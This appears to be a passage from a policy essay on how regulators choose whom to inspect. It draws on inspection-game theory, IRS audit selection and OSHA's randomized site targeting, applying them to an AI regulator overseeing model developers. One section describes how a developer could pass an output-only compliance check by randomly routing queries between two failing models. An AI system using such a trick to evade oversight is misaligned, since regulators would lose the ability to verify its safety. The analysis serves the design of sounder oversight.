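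The regulator should still keep quiet about whom it will inspect and when. The Belgian traffic police offer an example, which *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) studied with data from 2000 to 2003. The police announced that they would check speeds on a particular stretch of motorway within a six-hour window. They hid the radar and didn't say which direction it would cover or how long it would stay. Drivers on that stretch knew that the risk was unusually high, but they couldn't slow down for the radar and then speed up again.

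An AI regulator would do the equivalent by publishing each developer's chance of an evaluation this year, making the draw in private, and telling the developer only when the letter goes out. This works only for violations that leave a trace. Once the letter arrives, a developer can't run the safety tests it skipped last spring, but it might be able to write the missing paperwork after the fact.

A fair amount of theory supports hiding the draw. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) that summarises the literature on audits, random audits do better than predictable ones when checks are costly and people can hide what they do. In some studies, random audits are better even when checks cost nothing.

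Fixed inspection dates can be useful, however. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm both to learn its quality and to give it a reason to keep quality up. The regulator should inspect at regular intervals if learning matters most, and at random if incentives matter most. An AI regulator could reasonably do both by scheduling a review of each major AI model and inspecting everything else at random.

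### Why a regulator may not keep its word

If an announced inspection rate works, inspectors find no violations. Each inspection still costs 1 million, and after a few years of clean reports, someone in charge of the budget will question the spending. Even a well-meaning regulator will be tempted to skip promised inspections, especially when something urgent comes up. An AI agency that had promised six random evaluations this year, and then learned in July that two companies' models had broken into other organisations, would probably have done fewer than six.

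Developers can anticipate this temptation. If they expect the regulator to give in to it, the announcement changes nothing and both sides return to the equilibrium with its 5% of violations.

Police forces sometimes try to deter crime without sustained enforcement. Eeckhout and colleagues cite the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who recommended well-publicised crackdowns followed by secret "backdowns", but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. An AI regulator's bluff would probably fail quickly, because the thirty developers and their lawyers would compare notes.

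The Belgian police set their schedule at least a month ahead and appear to have always carried out the checks they planned. A regulator could copy this by making its draw for the whole year in January, in front of an outside witness, and later publishing how many of the inspections it carried out. Legislators could also write a minimum number of inspections into the law.

Another option is to pay a separate body to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that this can restore commitment, because the body has its own reason to carry out inspections the regulator would rather skip, but that it could also allow inspectors to collude with the firms they inspect. The risk is real in AI because many qualified testers already work for developers or hope to.

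### One inspection for five developers

With several developers, the regulator also has to decide how to divide its inspections. Suppose there are five developers and enough staff for one inspection a year. Each developer has its own b and F, so each starts to comply at its own inspection rate, b / (b + F). For simplicity, assume that a developer inspected at exactly this rate complies.

| Developer | Inspection rate needed | Harm if it violates |
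|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 |
| B | 0.4 | 60 |
| C | 0.25 | 30 |
| D | 0.2 | 20 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 |

A fair solution is to give each developer a 0.2 chance of inspection. D and E then comply, which prevents harm of 25. A, B and C still violate, so three fifths of the regulator's effort deters nobody, and E's chance of inspection is twice what is needed to deter it.

The regulator could instead put ten tickets in a hat, five for A, four for B and one for E, and draw one each year. These three developers then face exactly the inspection rates needed to deter them, and the harm prevented rises to 165. C and D know they won't be inspected, and do harm of 50. No other way of dividing the single inspection prevents more harm.

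The regulator has to publish the tickets for this to work. If it kept them secret, the developers would not know who was at risk and might reasonably assume a one-in-five chance each, which would bring back the result of the even split. Lando and Shavell (2004), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, argued for concentrating enforcement in this way even when all the potential offenders are equally likely to offend. In their example, everyone who files a tax return can gain $100 by a false claim, the penalty is $1,000, and the staff can audit 6% of returns. Spread evenly, the audits deter nobody, because the expected penalty is only $60. If the authority announces that it will audit 12% of people whose surnames begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120 and they all stay honest, while the other half cheat as they would have under even auditing.

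In the general version, there is some rate at which each inspector does the most good. If that rate is 30% and the agency can manage only 10% across the board, it should apply 30% to a third of the population and ignore the rest. With more staff it should cover everyone, possibly at two different rates. It never needs more than two, as long as the people look alike. (The five developers don't, which is why their hat contains three different numbers of tickets.)

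Lando and Shavell attach several conditions:

- People must know where the enforcement is.
- They must not be able to escape it cheaply. Taxpayers won't change their surnames to avoid an audit, but an AI developer might be able to move a model into a less closely watched category.
- The agency must be short of staff. If it could hire more inspectors at a constant cost, it should extend the best rate to everyone. In the example above, another 0.45 of an inspection a year would deter C and D as well.

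The last condition describes the AI Office fairly well for now, since its extra posts depend on the 2027 budget.

Das and colleagues found a similar sharp threshold when the auditor has a fixed budget. In their two-category example with 100 people, no policy can rule out the outcome where everyone lies if the budget is 25 audits or fewer. The best the auditor can do is spend the whole budget on the most profitable claim. The calculation assumes that each person is too small to affect the overall outcome. This is true of benefit claimants but not of thirty AI developers, so the calculation is only a rough guide here.

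### Evidence from Belgian speed checks

Eeckhout and colleagues developed a similar theory to explain police crackdowns. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other 50 do unless they are certain that the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose that 50 citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue eyes, with 25 potential criminals in each group. If the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend. Eye colour has nothing to do with crime, and people use it only to know which group they are in.

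On the two main motorways in the Belgian data, the chance of being monitored was about 20 to 24% when an announcement was in effect, compared with 1 or 2% at other times. The share of drivers who were speeding fell by 5 to 19% during announced periods, depending on the motorway and the statistical method. On a third, shorter road, it fell by 2 to 9%.

These effects are small for a risk that rose more than tenfold. In the tax example everyone in the targeted group becomes honest, whereas on the Belgian roads at least four out of five speeders kept speeding. Some probably hadn't heard the announcement. Others may have had a needed rate above 24%, or may not have weighed the risk at all. Companies with compliance departments are likely to pay closer attention than drivers, but unlike the five developers in the table, real developers probably won't all switch at once.

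The police rotated the checks between roads, which the theory doesn't require. Eeckhout and colleagues think they did this to share the burden fairly. An AI regulator might want to rotate its inspections too, since it would be hard to tell a company that it will be on the list forever. But a developer might be able to put off a risky training run until its turn has passed, whereas a driver can't easily put off a journey by six hours.

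A regulator can also save inspections by basing each developer's inspection rate on its record. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives a worked example for companies that run AI models on behalf of others, in which an auditor who responds to suspicious signals can cut the baseline audit rate from 37% to 14.5%.

### Unknown gains and missed violations

The hat with ten tickets assumes that the regulator knows exactly what rate each developer needs. In practice it has to estimate what a company saves by skipping a test and how much it fears a fine. Suppose the rate A needs is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Five tickets are then enough only two times out of three, and the expected harm prevented falls from 165 to about 132. The regulator would do better to give E's ticket to A, leaving six tickets for A and four for B, which prevents harm of 160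 whichever of the three rates is right. When the regulator is unsure how much developers gain by skipping tests, it can be worth giving up a small developer to have a safety margin on a large one.

The case for concentrating inspections at all gets weaker if the regulator knows very little about what developers gain by breaking the rules. Lando and Shavell found that an even inspection rate is best when most potential offenders have little to gain and larger gains are increasingly rare, as did Eeckhout and colleagues. The first few inspections then deter the most people, so spreading inspections evenly deters more people than concentrating them. Nobody has measured how gains are distributed among AI developers.

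Imperfect detection is a bigger problem. If an inspection finds a violation only 80% of the time, every required inspection rate rises by a quarter. With one inspection a year, the best plan changes as follows.

| Chance that an inspection finds a violation | Best plan | Harm prevented | Harm prevented by an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A 50%, B 40%, E 10% | 165 | 25 |
| 80% | A 62.5%, C 31.25% | 130 | 5 |
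| 50% | A 100% | 100 | 5 |

Concentrating inspections still works much better than splitting them evenly, but the list of developers to inspect gets shorter, and B, the second most dangerous developer, drops off it at 80% detection. At 50% detection, the figure used in the earlier example of thirty developers, the regulator inspects A every year and nobody else, so it no longer has a random draw to keep secret.

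The regulator may therefore do better to make each inspection more thorough before adding more inspections. In Lin and colleagues' model, the chance of catching a poor deletion rises with the number of tests. If one test catches a violation 40% of the time, three independent tests catch it 78% of the time. They point out that tests on the same AI model may tend to produce the same errors, in which case the second and third tests improve detection by less. Careless deletion is also easier to detect than nearly adequate deletion, so the auditor needs the most tests for companies that almost comply.

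More tests won't help if a developer can satisfy the rule without fixing its models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) studies regulators who can see only a model's answers. Suppose a rule allows no more than 10% errors in any language. One model makes 2% errors in English and 14% in French, and another makes 14% in English and 2% in French. Both break the rule, but a developer that sends each question to one of them at random will average 8% errors in both languages and pass.

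Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator can keep out every offender without keeping out any compliant firms only if every mixture of failing models also fails. Rules with a checklist of separate criteria usually don't meet this condition. An inspector with access to the developer's systems could at least find out that the developer was mixing two models, and test each one separately.

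## The US tax authority: risk scores and random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, has the same shortage of inspectors on a far larger scale. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, it processed almost 162.8 million individual tax returns, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), and started audits of about 307,000 individuals, based on counts in Taxgirl (2026). That is fewer than one audit for every 500 returns.

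The IRS also roughly follows the inspection game's recommendation to publish the inspection rate but keep secret who will be inspected. For 2021 returns, the IRS's *Compliance presence* gives an audit rate of 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% between $1 million and $5 million. The agency does not reveal how it picks returns within those groups.

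### A secret score and a random sample

One of the IRS's main tools is a risk score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. The score comes from random audits in the IRS's National Research Program, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study co-written by IRS staff. Each year the program sorts taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws about 15,000 returns at random from within those classes. Auditors check these returns almost line by line.

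The IRS then fits a formula to the results, using a version of linear discriminant analysis. The formula combines the entries on a return in the way that best separates returns needing a large correction from the rest. The IRS scores every new return with this formula, and a high score makes an ordinary audit more likely. Ordinary audits are much narrower than the research ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of audits happen by post and tend to cover only a few issues. It adds that the IRS uses simple rules and examiners' judgement to choose returns, as well as the scores.

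Random audits made up only about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns, but the IRS relies on them for the DIF and for its estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It doesn't use its ordinary audits for either purpose. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the estimated gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

### Why the score can't learn from ordinary audits

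Suppose a tax authority has always suspected restaurants, so it audits 90 restaurants and 10 consultants. In fact, 20% of restaurants and 30% of consultants underpay. The auditors catch 18 restaurants and, by bad luck, only one consultant. (The chance of finding one or none among the ten is about 15%.) A score fitted to these results rates restaurants at 20% and consultants at 10%, so the next year all 100 audits go to restaurants. The auditors find about 20 underpayers, which seems to confirm the score. Because the authority never audits consultants again, it doesn't learn that the score is wrong.

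More data of the same kind doesn't help. After ten years the authority would have 1,000 audits, but still only ten of consultants. The authority finds out whether a return was wrong only if it chose to audit that return, which Elzayn and colleagues call the selective labels problem.

The authority could guard against a wrong score by auditing ten consultants at random every year. If the score were right, the authority would catch about one fewer underpayer a year, because ten restaurant audits would have found two and ten consultant audits would find one. If the score were wrong, the authority would probably notice within a few years and could move most of its audits to consultants. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploitation, which means using what you already believe, and exploration, which means putting some effort into checking whether it is true.

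Random audits don't reveal everything either. GAO reports that the IRS makes a statistical adjustment for what its research auditors miss, which raises its estimate of tax underreported by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. By the IRS's own estimate, then, even a line-by-line check finds only about half of the underreported tax. The IRS had not worked out why. It told GAO that even its best examiners might not consistently catch everything in complicated business returns, so the score may be weakest for people who file them.

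### What it costs to keep some audits random

Henderson and colleagues tested how much revenue the IRS would lose by keeping some randomness in its choice of audits. They took the research audits from 2006 to 2014 and hid the results. Each selection method had to pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, learning the results after a delay. It also had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns, including those it had not picked. They repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

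| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a small random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

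The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns for which a model predicts similar underpayment. It then picks a group at random, with higher odds for riskier groups, and picks a random return within it. Every return therefore has some chance of an audit, and the authority knows that chance. An audited return that had a one-in-five chance counts five times in the estimate, and one that had a one-in-a-hundred chance counts a hundred times. This weighting corrects for auditing risky returns more often.

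Compared with always taking the highest predictions, the method gave up about 5% of the revenue and removed nearly all of the bias. But its estimates had a spread of 31%, so the estimate from any one run could easily be a third too high or too low, even though the errors cancel out on average. An authority that needed a reliable figure every year would have to accept less revenue or do more audits.

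The test probably overstated how well the method that always picked the highest predictions would work in practice, for two reasons. Every method began with two years of purely random audits, so even this method had 1,200 unbiased results to learn from. The test also used old returns, so taxpayers couldn't react to who was being audited. In practice, consultants who worked out that nobody audits consultants would have a reason to underpay.

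### What the score is meant to predict

Which kind of error the IRS should look for is a policy choice, and a random sample can't settle it. Elzayn and colleagues found that this choice had large effects that nobody seems to have intended.

The researchers studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, along with nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the true disparity. For some taxpayers, they could check the assumptions behind this range against records of self-reported race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

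Much of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than most other taxpayers, but that didn't fully explain the gap, because Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Differences in underreported tax didn't fully explain it either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

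The main explanation was what the score was designed to find. The IRS says that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. Suppose one claimant hides business income and underpays by $10,000, including $2,000 from a credit he shouldn't have received, while another wrongly claims a child and receives $3,500 too much in credits. A score for overclaimed credits would rank the second claimant higher, but a score for total underpayment would rank the first higher. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the largest hidden business incomes were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

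The researchers used the random audits to simulate both targets. Black claimants were selected at a higher rate than others when the simulated score was designed to predict overclaimed credits, and at a lower rate when it was designed to predict total underpayment. Audits chosen for total underpayment also found more unpaid tax than the same number chosen for overclaimed credits. The real formula is confidential, so the simulation can only approximate it. The researchers think the model's design, as well as its target, may add to the disparity. For instance, the model may be worse at predicting whether a child lives with the taxpayer for some groups than for others.

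Audits of business income cost more, which gave the IRS a practical reason for its choice. An examiner can close the average audit of a credit claimant in five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Auditing credit claimants therefore lets each examiner close many cases, but it recovers less of the missing tax.

The same thing can happen with income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, 2022) used IRS data from 2010 to 2014 to compare simple models with more flexible ones that sort returns into compliant and non-compliant. The flexible models moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. A better classifier could do this if it ranks returns by the chance of an error, because it would put a 90% chance of a $500 error ahead of a 40% chance of a $100,000 error. Even a very accurate classifier may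 therefore select the wrong returns to audit.

### What an audit earns in later years

An authority could instead rank audits by the revenue they raise per dollar spent. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from the IRS's internal accounts and its logs of individual audits. An additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raised more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

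Most of the revenue from an audit comes in later years, because people pay more tax after being audited, an effect called specific deterrence. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) estimate that the initial return averages $2.17 for each dollar spent, rising to $3.20 for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income. Boning and colleagues report that the later revenue is at least three times the initial revenue, so an agency that counted only what its auditors found would miss at least three quarters of the total.

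The researchers could measure the later effect only because some audits were random. Taxpayers whom the IRS picks by score already differ from other people, so comparing their later payments would mix the effect of the audit with the reasons for choosing them. With a random audit, any later difference from similar unaudited taxpayers must come from the audit or from chance. The research sample therefore also lets the IRS measure the effect of inspection, which few regulators know.

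Emily Black found that a narrow focus on return on investment could shift audits away from the rich, which seems to conflict with the 12-to-1 return on audits at the top of the income range. The studies probably address different questions. Boning and colleagues measured the return on audits across whole income groups. An algorithm looks for the best individual tax returns to audit, and tens of millions of low-income tax returns may include plenty with a nearly certain error that costs little to audit. Either way, an authority has to decide whether to count later compliance before it compares returns on investment.

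### Fewer auditors since 2025

The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 in the first five months of 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the number of staff who audit returns and collect debts fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 19,612 a year later, and to 17,517 by January 2026. The IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents, who examine financial records, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

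The number of new audits also fell. The inspector general reports that new audits of individuals fell 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, although the rounded counts in Taxgirl, about 387,000 and 307,000, imply 21%. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell from about 58,000 to 43,000. Audit revenue dropped from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

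Treasury officials disagree. They told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The increase is weak evidence about audits started since the cuts, because audits often take years to bring in money and enforcement revenue also includes the collection of old debts.

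The mix of audits also changed. Additional tax proposed after postal audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025, while the total for all audits was lower than two years before. An agency that loses its most skilled examiners can still conduct audits by post. An AI regulator with few technical staff could similarly shift toward simpler inspections without deciding to.

The cuts also affected the people who improve the selection rule. The IRS had been testing an AI method for choosing its research sample. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by 2026 the research group responsible for this kind of work had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time.

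### Records from someone else

The IRS gets most people to report most of their income correctly without auditing them. The best evidence on why comes from a Danish experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

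The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that employers, banks or other third parties had already reported to the authority. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

American figures show the same pattern. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that people report 99% of wages accurately because employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. GAO puts the misreporting rate at 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as a sole trader's profits.

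Becker's arithmetic explains the difference. Doubling IRS audits would raise an average taxpayer's chance of being audited from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Employers' reports raise the chance of detecting hidden wages to nearly 100% for every employee, and a computer does the checking. According to the IRS, this document matching produced 987,460 cases and $5.9 billion in extra tax in fiscal year 2025. The average case was worth only about $6,000, compared with $54,000 for an audit, but these figures exclude the larger benefit, which is the wages that nobody tries to hide.

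A recent change in the law may show what happens without outside records. In 2025 Congress created a tax deduction for overtime pay but waived the requirement that employers report overtime separately for that year. By mid-April 2026, Holtzblatt says, 25 million filers had claimed the deduction. The Tax Policy Center had estimated that 9% of taxpayers would benefit, or about 15 million of the returns the IRS processes in a year. She notes that the two figures use somewhat different definitions, though probably not different enough to explain the gap. Some of the extra claims are probably honest mistakes, since the instructions fill three pages of small print.

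Outside records can also reveal people who file no return. The IRS used them to close 592,773 cases against such people in 2025. Risk scores could not have identified these people, because the IRS calculates the scores from filed returns.

### From taxpayers to AI developers

An AI regulator could not build anything like the DIF. The IRS has about 15,000 new random audits a year to learn from, and Henderson and colleagues considered even their sample too small for neural networks. A regulator overseeing thirty developers might know of only three that had committed serious violations. Suppose it collected 500 yes-or-no facts about each developer, as many as the entries in the Henderson data. Suppose also that each fact was true of half the developers and unrelated to safety. By chance alone, about 56 of those facts would be true of all three violators, so a formula fitted to this data would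 match the past violations perfectly but would not help predict new ones.

Random checks can't measure the violation rate well either. If the regulator evaluated five of the thirty developers at random and found one violator, the true number of violators could plausibly be from 1 to 20, even if its evaluations never missed a violation. Pooling several years of results would narrow the range, but by then the developers would have new models and new staff. The IRS can tolerate a tax-gap estimate that arrives six years after the last tax year it covers, but after a similar delay an AI regulator's estimate would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

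The EU's AI Office should still keep some checks random, for the same reason the consultants needed them. If it questions only the makers of the most advanced models, it will never find out whether it is right about the other developers. One or two random information requests a year would be too few to produce a reliable statistic, but a bad answer from a developer nobody suspected would be a good reason to change the list.

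The regulator could also get a larger sample by drawing it inside each developer. A developer of advanced models may run thousands of safety tests. The regulator could ask for the full list, pick 60 at random and have outside experts repeat them. If the developer had misreported 5% of its results, the sample would include at least one of the misreported results about 95% of the time. But the developer supplies the list, so the sample can't include tests it left out or never ran.

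An AI regulator needs to choose its target even more carefully than a tax authority does. The IRS can measure both a wrongly claimed child and a hidden business in dollars, and it still ended up pursuing the smaller sums. A missing training-data form and a skipped test of whether a model helps with biological weapons have no common unit. A regulator that simply counts violations will mostly look for missing forms, its equivalent of the five-hour audit, because anyone can check for them in minutes. It would do better to list the harms it wants to prevent and rank its checks by how much each could reduce them, even if the ranking is rough.

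Outside records might help an AI regulator more than any change in the selection rule. Cloud providers' records of computing use could reveal a large training run that a developer hadn't declared, and outside testing companies could send safety test results straight to the regulator. But employers report wages reliably partly because they deduct them from their own taxable profits, so they gain nothing by understating them. A testing company that wants another contract from the developer has no such reason to be frank. Someone will also still have to inspect developers, because no one else has a record of much of what a regulator most wants to know, such as whether a developer ignored a worrying result.

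## US workplace safety: the riskiest sites or the most improvable ones

Random tax audits let researchers measure how an audit changes what people pay later, and random safety inspections can let them measure how an inspection changes later injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator for workplace safety, and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). For years OSHA chose some of the workplaces it visited at random. Economists have used this random selection to find out whether inspectors should go to the most dangerous workplaces or to the ones that a visit would improve most.

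### How OSHA picks its sites

OSHA's main programme for planned visits outside construction, Site-Specific Targeting (SST), covers workplaces with at least 20 employees. The current rules, in OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), took effect on 20 May 2025 and lapse after two years unless the agency replaces them. Employers send in a yearly summary of injuries. From this OSHA works out a rate, the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. It then lists four kinds of workplace:

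- those with high rates in 2023, with one cut-off for manufacturing and another for everything else
- those with at least twice the national average rate in 2022 whose rates rose every year from 2021 to 2023
- a random sample of those with low rates, to check that their figures are true
- a random sample of those that should have sent in a summary and didn't

Each local office uses software to draw a random batch of 5 to 50 sites from its list. The office must generally open an inspection at every site in the batch before starting another batch, so a manager can't skip difficult sites. A site that has had a full inspection in the past 36 months comes off the list.

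OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting (SST) programme is small. It produced 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, or about 390 a year, while the government's 2026 budget proposal planned for 24,929 OSHA inspections of all kinds, according to ISHN's *Workplace Safety News*. OSHA normally gives priority to visits prompted by complaints, deaths and referrals. It calls SST effective because inspectors found more violations per visit than on other planned inspections, though about the same number of serious ones. Violation counts are weak evidence of how many injuries the visits prevented.

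### What happened at sites that won the draw

The first good evidence came from California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. With about 800 workplaces, the study could have missed a small loss of jobs.

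The same three economists then studied the federal programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), using SST lists from 2001 to 2010. In those years OSHA made a primary list of roughly 3,500 sites with the highest injury rates and a secondary list of about 7,000 with the next highest. If an office couldn't visit every site on its list, it entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software selected sites randomly. The researchers compared 6,977 cases in which a site was selected with 9,164 in which it wasn't.

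Being selected in the draw reduced serious injuries, meaning those that cause days away from work, by about 3.5%. This understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces never had an SST inspection and more than a quarter of those not selected had one within four years. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

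The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, relies on the analysis that the researchers specified in advance. In that analysis, injuries fell by 4% at inspected sites, or 0.8 injuries, and chance alone would produce a result that strong about 7% of the time. The 4% figure is probably too low because it doesn't correct for control sites that were inspected later. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), a separate government-commissioned trial, found no significant effect at 2,520 worksites. But it could only rule out reductions in injury rates of more than 40%, so it doesn't contradict a fall of 4% or 9%.

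The visits look worthwhile on either estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, more than twelve times OSHA's cost.

### One bad year

Without the random draw, the programme would have looked far more effective than it was. Suppose 1,000 similar sites each average four serious injuries a year. By chance alone, about 21 of them will have nine or more in any given year. Those sites are no more dangerous than the others, so they will average about four the next year. If inspectors visited all 21 between the two years, injuries there would fall by more than half even if the visits had no effect.

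A firm that has had a bad year usually improves the next year even without an inspection, as Toffel points out in *OSHA Inspections* (Blanding 2012). Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The SST studies account for it by comparing inspected sites with sites that had equally bad years but were not picked in the draw for inspection.

Regression to the mean also makes a single year's injuries a poor basis for choosing sites. If OSHA instead looked for an average of nine or more injuries a year over four years, the chance that any of the 1,000 sites would qualify by luck would be about 1%. The current rules partly allow for this with the list of sites with rising rates, but the high-rate list still uses one year. An inspector visiting in spring 2027 could be following up injuries from early 2023.

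### Three other ways to choose

Johnson and colleagues used the draw to estimate what OSHA would have achieved with other selection rules. They trained two models on about thirty facts about each site, including its size, industry, past injuries, complaints and how promptly it paid its bills.

The first model, trained on sites that had lost the draw, predicted how many serious injuries a site would have if nobody inspected it. The second, a causal forest, estimated the effect of inspecting a site. It grouped similar sites and compared the winners and losers of the draw within each group. If small old factories that won had far fewer injuries than those that lost, the model predicted a large effect for that kind of site.

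The researchers trained the models on a random half of the sites and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. Conversable Economist quotes the results, which hold the number of inspections fixed:

| Rule for choosing sites | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's rule |
|---|---|
| OSHA's rule: injury rate two years earlier | 1.0 times |
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times |
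| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest estimated inspection effect | 2.2 times |

The best rule would have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over the decade, a benefit of nearly $1 billion, according to the researchers' own summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024).

The simplest change produces three quarters of the gain. It needs no machine learning, and an inspector can explain it to an employer. Some of that gain probably comes from counting injuries instead of injuries per worker. A site with 50 workers and 10 injuries has a higher injury rate than one with 1,000 workers and 60 injuries, but a 9% fall in injuries means about one fewer at the first site and more than five fewer at the second.

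The evidence doesn't show that ranking by inspection effect beats ranking by risk. The difference between 2.1 and 2.2 is tiny. In a further test on the lists from 2007 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues found that the sites with the most predicted injuries improved at least as much as those with the largest estimated effects, though the margins of error were wide. The total gain also depends on the method. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017), a conference version of the study, used another algorithm and estimated the gain at 66%.

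These estimates leave out general deterrence, but the researchers checked for it. Sites just above a list's cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than sites just below. Among sites that weren't inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the next year than those below. OSHA didn't tell sites they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year, so managers had little reason to feel threatened. The inspection game would predict this result for a regulator that doesn't disclose its inspection rates.

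### When the highest risk score is the wrong choice

Risk can fail badly as a guide in a particular case, even if it was a good one for OSHA. In a hypothetical example, a foundry does dangerous work but follows the rules and has a good safety manager, a warehouse has never trained its forklift drivers, and a bakery has a broken guard on its only slicing machine.

| Site | Serious injuries a year without a visit | Share a visit would prevent | Injuries prevented |
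|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Warehouse | 8 | 25% | 2 |
| Bakery | 2 | 50% | 1 |

The inspection effect is the product of the two columns, and it is largest at the warehouse. An inspector who chose by risk score would go to the foundry, where a visit would do the least good. Choosing the bakery, which would improve by the largest percentage, would also be a mistake because it has few injuries to prevent.

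The worst offenders may respond least to inspections, for a reason that applies beyond workplace safety. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) describes a model in which the same push changes people's behaviour most when that behaviour is most uncertain. If the model applies to rule-breaking, the best firm to visit is one that is about as likely to commit a violation as not. A visit that lowers such a firm's chance of a violation from 50% to 38% would lower it only from 95% to 92% at a firm that is almost certain to offend, and from 5% to 3% at one that hardly ever does.

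Predicting how a firm would respond to an inspection is difficult. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to headaches, to compare helping the people at highest risk with helping those who would benefit most. Choosing by benefit did substantially better when the model had part of the outcomes in advance. With only the data a real agency would have, most of the trials couldn't support accurate estimates of who would benefit.

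### A careful developer with a dangerous model

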